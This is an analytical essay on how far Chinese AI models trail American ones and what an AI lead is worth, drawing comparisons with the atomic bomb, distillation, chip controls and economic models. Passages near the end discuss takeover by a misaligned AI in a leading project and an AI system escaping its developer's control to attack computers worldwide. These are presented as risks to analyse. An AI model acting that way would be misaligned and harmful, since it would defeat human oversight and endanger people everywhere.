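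News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages compare test scores and are a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries. A gap of 8 points at a score of 160 on Epoch's index is only 5 per cent, yet it represents about seven months of progress.

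### What a follower can copy

Much of the knowledge behind frontier AI spreads without theft, because researchers publish papers, talk to each other and change employers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information. But the leaders can read their followers' papers too, so open exchange helps both sides and narrows the gap less than it seems to.

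Open-weight models give a follower the finished product, as the American bombers at Vladivostok did, except that anyone can copy the files exactly at almost no cost. A state that only wanted to use AI could download a Chinese model and be some months behind the frontier, but it would still not know how to make the next model.

The most disputed route is distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from those that work. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on a stronger model's answers. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000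 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Chinese firms have distilled American models on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. Individual accusations are harder to check. As ignacyr points out in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 without publishing any proof. Moonshot replied that Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before Kimi K3, too short a time to train such a model. That is a fair answer about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from Anthropic's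 earlier models.

How much distillation helps followers is uncertain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the American advantage in computing should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half. ChinaTalk, which reports the estimate, thinks the total benefit of following is a little larger. It prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's shelter, because followers also buy specialised training data months later at a lower price. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

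Other analysts think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls it helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan told a US House committee that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts saw other explanations for the companies' progress, including efficiency. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer match a frontier model with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. It adds that the developer still needs the equipment and experience to run its own reinforcement learning.

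IFP's subtraction leaves a lag of six and a half months, close to the measured lag. This agreement is only weak support, because the evidence on distillation is scarce and any other source of help that shortened the lag by six months would fit as well. American laboratories tightened their defences from August 2026, which may provide a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data its copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation shortens the lag by half a year, the gap should widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap might reach nine months, but listed export controls and China's still-maturing chips as causes alongside the crackdown.

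Followers in AI can learn from published knowledge, much as memory chip makers could learn from licences, conferences and rivals' staff. Distillation is more like the Soviet copying of IBM's computers, since a follower can't start until the leader has released something to copy. It takes months instead of the Soviets' seven or eight years because it needs no new factories.

### Chips in place of uranium

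Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

Like bomb material, chips can't be replaced by information, and the leader tries to keep them from others. General Groves bought up the world's known uranium, and the United States restricts exports of its best AI chips. Followers then look for other ways to get them. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that Chinese developers mostly use American chips that they stockpiled before the controls or smuggled through countries such as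 Singapore and Malaysia. He cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. He adds that the American advantage would shrink to about twofold if Washington allowed sales of better chips.

The Soviet Union solved its uranium shortage by finding ore in Saxony, which no American policy could have prevented. China's chip supply depends much more on American policy, since its own chip factories are about five years behind. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would profit from both measures, so its estimate deserves some caution, though the lower end is close to what IFP's calculation implies.

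Following in AI is also harder than following in nuclear weapons in one respect, because each generation of frontier models needs more compute. A few kilograms of plutonium were enough for a bomb in 1949, and that amount did not rise every year. A follower in AI has to keep enlarging its compute supply, as memory makers had to keep building factories.

Electricity and data matter less than many people assume. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot make up for chips China does not have. She also doubts that China gains much from its stock of data, because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet.

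### People and practice

The nearest thing to tacit knowledge in AI is the skill of running experiments and large training runs, which followers gain through practice. Zhipu was founded in 2019, and researchers at Tsinghua University published the first of its GLM models in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this long experience as the simplest explanation for how a fairly small Zhipu model could match the leading public American ones. Practice also requires chips. Epoch finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research computing.

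Samsung gained skill by hiring people from the leaders, and Chinese companies have tried the same. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both came back from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. She puts Chinese pay at roughly an eighth of the American level. For people early in their careers, Epoch found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. On either estimate, Chinese companies can't outbid the leader for staff as Samsung outbid Toshiba.

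Follower states can train their own researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. China's skill in AI is therefore closest to that of the Soviet physicists, who could use Fuchs's reports well because they were already good at physics.

### What following costs

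Using AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. The British institute compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while a DeepSeek model with similar skill, released five months later, cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for the American model it matched. These figures are based on the companies' advertised prices, which may not cover their costs. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

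Building such a model costs far more than using one, and the most famous figure for that cost is misleading. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 seemed to rival the best American models, and reports said that DeepSeek had spent only about 6 million dollars on training. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3, where the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour. It leaves out research, earlier experiments, salaries and buying the chips. Epoch thinks R1 took about a tenth of the computing of OpenAI's comparable model, though its figure for OpenAI's model is a rough guess.

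A late start explains much of this saving. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, and scored 11 points higher. An open-weight model that OpenAI released that August took 4.9 × 10²⁴ and scored 3 points higher than V3. So developers who start two years later get a better model with less computing, wherever they work. Alexander likewise concludes that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones and that most claims otherwise come from miscounting chips.

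*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that a follower might be able to match a given model a year later with a sixtieth of the computing. A critic objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computing inefficiently. Without those models, the critic expected the yearly savings to be closer to earlier estimates, which mostly track how fast the frontier's own methods improve.

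The rate matters because it determines how long a follower with fewer chips must wait. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the computing needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of E each year, then:

lag in years = ln R / ln E

| Yearly fall in computing needed (E) | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 14 months |
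| 60 times | 7 months | 8 months |

IFP's figure of 13 months for a 16-fold gap corresponds to an E of about 13. At the rate of 60, China's compute shortage would explain most of the measured lag without a separate allowance for distillation. But that rate already includes whatever distillation contributed to later models, so it isn't evidence that followers would do as well without distillation. The formula also assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into training.

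Mansfield found that followers of ordinary commercial products spent on average about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent. His figure included research and factories, so it cannot be compared directly with the tenth of the computing that AI followers use, which covers only the final training run. Cheap models also earn little. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves them less money for the next generation of models.

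### Is China following on purpose?

Alexander describes China as deliberately accepting models one or two years behind the American ones while it builds up its own chip industry over about ten years. It would try to win by putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. He thinks this plan makes sense only if Chinese leaders do not expect AI to start improving itself rapidly, because if it did, a lead of a year or two could be decisive.

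The essayist Gwern Branwen has read Chinese policy in a similar way, relying partly on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a 2024 visit. Hsu reported national plans for data centres and chips, and a "quiet confidence" among scientists and investors that China would not fall far behind. This is weak evidence that China has decided to follow, because the people he met expected to keep up in the race for AGI and he did not describe anyone choosing to come second.

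The companies do not behave like parts of one project either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong laboratories, compared with three leading ones in the United States. They choose their own strategies, and Baidu began publishing its models after DeepSeek's success while Alibaba has moved towards keeping its own closed. They also compete to release strong models quickly. When the head of Zhipu said that the gap with the United States might be widening, he did not present it as part of a plan. Qian adds that foreign observers often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

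Some distillation of American models is deliberate. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found published work on copying these models' reasoning. Some of this work is about avoiding detection, and much of that is by researchers with links to the armed forces or the defence industry. A White House memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026) called distillation campaigns by firms based mainly in China "deliberate" and "industrial-scale". Neither source establishes that the Chinese government directs the companies or wants them to stay behind.

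A shortage of chips and the low cost of copying would make Chinese companies followers even if nobody had planned it. The industry looks more like Japan's memory makers, which were rival companies encouraged by their government, than like Beria's committee. A government that meant to follow would have to hold its companies back when they could lead, and there is no sign that Beijing has done so.

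### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, American laboratories paused some of their work after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider, indefinite pause, according to the Associated Press.

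Nobody seems to have measured how these pauses affected the gap, and current methods could hardly detect the effect of a short pause. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in two weeks, and Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal. Even the progress of two months, a little over 2 points, is within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The pauses also overlapped with the new defences against distillation, which should have had the opposite effect, widening the gap. Later estimates still put the lag at six or seven months, but they rely largely on models that came out before any effect would show.

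ChinaTalk argues that a longer slowdown might shrink the American lead less than most people expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. IFP's figures imply that each halving of the American advantage in compute shortens the lead by a little over three months, so a developer that gave up half its chips would still be well ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies could do with their own chips, people and data from what those companies get from the United States, including smuggled chips and answers from American models to train on. The more Chinese progress depends on the United States, the more an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too.

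Delaying releases has a different effect from stopping training. If American laboratories kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers could learn from it only six months later. If, as ChinaTalk assumes, following gains a developer about six months, the real gap would hardly change. The published gap would shrink at first, because the indexes count only models that outsiders can test.

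## What is a lead worth in AI, compared with the bomb?

The best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Whether a follower can accept that lag depends on what the leader could do in seven months. The extreme possibility is what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and came nowhere near dominating the world. Some writers conclude that an AI leader would do no better, while others expect AI to advance so fast that a few months would be worth more than those four years.

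### The argument from the lost monopoly

In his annual letter for 2025, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects that if American laboratories built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, Chinese laboratories would follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, he doubts that the United States would keep a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". Sam Roggeveen quotes the letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

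Roggeveen thinks this fits the Cold War better than the Second World War. That war would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. A short lead is therefore worth most to a state that is already fighting for its survival and has the least reason to hold back.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of business in China, also starts from the four-year monopoly in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society. He argues that software is much harder to guard than uranium or plutonium. He cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and new tests in which a publicly available OpenAI model matched Mythos at hacking. He thinks a leader would have to either use its new AI untested in an all-out surprise attack, which would bring devastating retaliation, or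 lose its advantage within weeks or months.

He adds that armies are slow to adopt new models. The American military can take more than 12 months to approve one for classified work, and he cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. If such delays are typical, a seven-month lead could be gone before the military used the model behind it.

Graylin puts the Chinese lag at two or three months, well below Epoch AI's average. His comparison with uranium also leaves out chips. The spies' information reached Moscow before the first American test, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium for a bomb. An AI follower can likewise get a method quickly but lack the chips to use it on the same scale.

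Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the atomic bomb as all or nothing, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Most military technology comes in degrees. When the United States developed stealth bombers, its rivals had aircraft that were somewhat easier to detect, and Alexander expects a state two years behind in AI to have somewhat worse AI. He makes an exception for AI that improves itself so quickly that a state six months behind finds that its rival has fusion power and starships, but he is sceptical that this will happen while computing power remains the limit.

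The bomb was an all-or-nothing weapon, and it did not bring the United States domination. AI comes in degrees, so a lead in it should bring less, but only if the leader would face the same obstacles, and it would not face all of them. In 1946 the Americans had nine bombs and few trained crews, and each new bomb needed more plutonium. A company that finishes an AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow on the same day. Another obstacle, the Soviet army's hold over Western Europe, has a modern counterpart in China's nuclear weapons, which can reach American cities.

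### A year ahead, and then what?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks people who want the United States to race what it would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government would then know that AGI is possible, have the first example to steal from or imitate, and start an emergency programme. The United States could sabotage Chinese computers on a huge scale, bomb Chinese data centres, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and then lose its lead. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options.

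Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. He writes that John von Neumann's idea of attacking Moscow at once would at least have preserved the monopoly, but that it was never going to happen.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Mateusz, who examined such plans at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large advantage would let a leading state impose its values on another country. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted.

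Those wars show how hard it is for a stronger state to control a country without suffering more losses than it will accept. They are weaker evidence about whether a leader could cripple a rival's industry or its AI programme, because that would not require an occupying army. A follower also has to consider that a future leader may accept losses that American presidents would not.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it raised military capability too quickly for rivals to match and could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. But if rivals expected both, they would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. In this argument the leader risks a preventive attack, whereas during the atomic monopoly the follower did. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states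 would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed others were going to.

Gwern's question assumes that the rival catches up about a year later. The strongest case against following denies that it would.

### Thirty years of progress in three

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one AI project could come to dominate even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project will become able to take over the world. He worried mainly about an AI in the leading project that did not share human goals, rather than about a government seeking conquest.

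It begins with military history. Kokotajlo borrows the Elo rating from chess, which turns the difference D between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point advantage gives about 91 per cent. He claims that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have had it over the world of 1910. Steam-powered iron ships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

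He then converts the 30 years to account for faster progress. The same amount of progress would take 3 years if it ran 10 times faster, and 0.3 years if it ran 100 times faster. The table applies his conversion to the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models, and to his own 3 years.

| Lead | Equivalent at 10 times the speed | At 30 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
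| 4 months | 3 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 7 months | 6 years | 18 years | 58 years |
| 14 months | 12 years | 35 years | 117 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

At the average lag, progress would have to run about 50 times faster than in the industrial era for the lead to be worth 30 years. Kokotajlo's scenario ends with a six-month lead that he says would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years. His multipliers for the speed of progress give 5 to 50 years, so 15 to 150 would require progress three times as fast as those multipliers imply.

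In his model, each project can use everything the world publishes plus its own secret discoveries. One project could therefore get far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

A numerical example shows how little this may achieve. Suppose the world publishes 78 discoveries a year, and the leader makes 12 more in secret and the runner-up 10. After three years the leader has 270 and the runner-up 264. The runner-up gains 88 a year, so it is less than a month behind. To be a full year ahead after three years, the leader would have to make about 39 secret discoveries a year, about four times as many as the runner-up. That is only about a third of the world's total, so Kokotajlo is right on the narrow point, but the leader still needs a very large advantage over its closest rival. He adds that discoveries would speed up further research, which would widen the gap faster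 than in this example.

The last step is that the leader can keep its secrets for long enough. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little while research speeds up enormously, because people and institutions will be much the same. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thinks a laboratory could run on money from investors or governments for about five years without having to sell its discoveries.

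A shortage of uranium and plutonium accounts for most of the Soviet delay, so the Soviet example supports the idea that a leader with far more chips could stay ahead even after its methods had leaked. It is poor evidence that methods leak slowly. AI methods have leaked quickly, partly through distillation, which is possible because American companies sell access to their models. Kokotajlo's scenario would begin when the leading companies stopped releasing their best work, which they could still decide to do.

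Other followers might also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to run than a trade embargo, since the research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. But Chinese companies already share much of their work without a coalition, by releasing open-weight models.

The atomic monopoly does not refute him, because the United States was four years ahead in one weapon and his argument is about a lead of thirty years across the board. Nuclear deterrence is a harder objection. Most of his examples come from before 1945, when a state could destroy an older fleet without risking its own cities. A state with today's weapons would still hesitate to attack the Soviet Union of 1990, which had tens of thousands of warheads. A thirty-year lead may therefore be worth much less against a nuclear power than it was in 1910, unless AI provides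 a way to find and destroy submarines and missiles.

Kokotajlo called the post an argument by analogy and was not very confident in it. It is still useful because it shows that a lead cannot be judged by its length in months alone, which Nelson and Phelps's catch-up model also implies.

### When a lead feeds itself

In Nelson and Phelps's equation, a gap only helps the follower, by giving it more to copy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, adds ways for a gap to help the leader. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower no longer has the means to restore the balance. The advantage concerns income and need not involve military power.

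His model follows two economic blocs and four gaps between them, each measured as a logarithm, so that a gap of zero means equality. They are the gap in the quality of AI technology (x), in how widely each economy uses it (z), in hardware (h) and in income per head (y). Once the leader's head start is over, they change as follows:

dx/dt = a·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + c·h

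The numbers a, b and c set how fast each gap shrinks or grows by itself. When one of them is negative, its gap closes as knowledge spreads. If a is −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. When a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research and the gap keeps widening, as in an intelligence explosion.

The other terms link the gaps. Wider use teaches developers how to improve their models (β), better models encourage wider use (ρ), higher income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of chips to run AI slows its spread (τ). If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is x + z.

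When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if a + b is negative and a·b is larger than β·ρ, meaning that advantages fade faster than technology and use reinforce each other. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so a·b (0.0625) is larger than β·ρ (0.005) and the follower catches up. In another, a and b are −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so a·b (0.04) is smaller than β·ρ (0.81) and the gap grows even though knowledge spreads quickly. A chip shortage does not necessarily help the follower either, because a richer leader can buy more chips and improve its models by using them.

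Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage in technology, use and hardware that lasted from 3 to 24 months. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | How fast investment responds | Gap closes (%) | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold (%) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (%) |
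|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

In this model, a longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. The strength of the links determined whether a lead lasted.

The percentages depend largely on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so *a* was positive in about five simulations in eight. A positive *a* means that AI speeds up its own improvement, and in those simulations the gap always grows. He based the upper limit partly on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain from automated AI research. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 simulations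 without a positive *a* reached that gap, nearly all because income paid for hardware. The results are therefore better evidence of what a lasting lead would require than of how likely one is.

Sytsma acknowledges other limits. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out allies and third countries. He found no evidence from which to estimate β or ρ. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, as Nelson and Phelps assumed, the model would produce a very large but finite gap instead of runaway growth.

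He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger policy slows both the leader's research and its hardware growth. At full strength it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without a positive a, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully. But such a policy requires power over the leader's supply of chips and equipment, and the United States now has more of that power over China than China has over the United States.

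Sytsma's conclusion in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, qualifies Wang's argument. A follower may match the leader's models and still fall behind in using them and in building data centres. A country that trails slightly in models could also gain the lasting advantage by using AI more widely. Graylin thinks China is already attempting this. He cites its 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots, though robots are an imperfect measure of how widely firms use AI.

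### Learning from accidents, or repeating them

Even if a lead soon fades, following can be dangerous because of accidents. A follower can avoid the leader's failures only if the leader reports them and the follower takes the time to act on them. The managers of the Soviet plutonium plant put the schedule ahead of preventing accidents.

Copying a model can also leave out the precautions its developer took. A company that distils a rival's model gains some of that model's ability without seeing the safety tests the rival ran or the versions it abandoned.

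Following does not protect a state from the leader's accidents. The Soviet plant poisoned its own workers and neighbours, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control could attack computers in any country. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk is highest if AI ability jumps suddenly and enormously during a race, which is also when a lead would be decisive. Alexander's explanation is that developers normally correct a system at one level before they build the next, and they would have no chance to do so if a system jumped many levels overnight. A follower who hopes to learn from the leader's mistakes is therefore assuming that it will survive the first serious one.

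Leaders can also help followers to be safe, and there are precedents among nuclear rivals. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, studies American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology. Its central example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation.

Ding argues that the kind of technology matters as well as the politics. A government can share a simple idea by describing it. In 1962, for example, an American official explained the purpose of the locks in a public speech, partly for Soviet listeners. A complex system depends on tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together to share it, and each side then risks revealing how its weapons are built. Ding concludes that such transfers need trust between the specialists. American and Russian laboratories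 built that trust in the 1990s.

Trust was harder to keep with China. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer in every branch and eager to learn. Weapons laboratories in the two countries began exchanges on nuclear security in 1994. The exchanges ended in 1999, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

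The same distinction probably applies to AI. A leader can publish a method for testing whether a model will help to build a weapon, and followers can use it without either side visiting the other. Sharing ways to contain a very capable model during training is more like sharing the complex nuclear systems, because engineers would have to show their rivals how they train it. The leader also has to consider whether rivals will move faster once they are safer. Graylin wants the two governments to talk about AI safety, since both have reason to fear a catastrophe caused by runaway AI.

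### What to watch for

Some of these disagreements concern facts that outsiders can observe, at least partly. The table lists observations that would favour each side.

| What to observe | Supports a lead that fades | Supports a lead that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag, now that American companies are blocking distillation | It stays near seven months | It grows to a year or more |
| Time between a company's first use of a model and its release | Weeks | Many months, while investors keep paying |
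| Speed of research once AI does much of it | Followers speed up as much as the leader | Only the leader speeds up |
| Computing power of the leading laboratories | China closes the roughly 16-fold gap | The gap widens as the leader reinvests its income |
| Nuclear retaliation | Submarines and mobile missiles remain hard to find | A leader shows that it can find or stop nearly all of them |

The third row is the most informative because it corresponds to the sign of *a* in Sytsma's model and to the speed-up in Kokotajlo's argument. A steady lag in months would be less informative, for the reason Kokotajlo gives.

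For accidents, the useful evidence would be whether a leader publishes an account of a failure and whether followers then change their own training.

A follower would probably see the most worrying evidence late, because public tests leave out any models that the leading companies have not released. In Sytsma's simulations, the same measures achieved less once the gap had widened, so a follower that waited for certainty while the gap grew would gain less from them.
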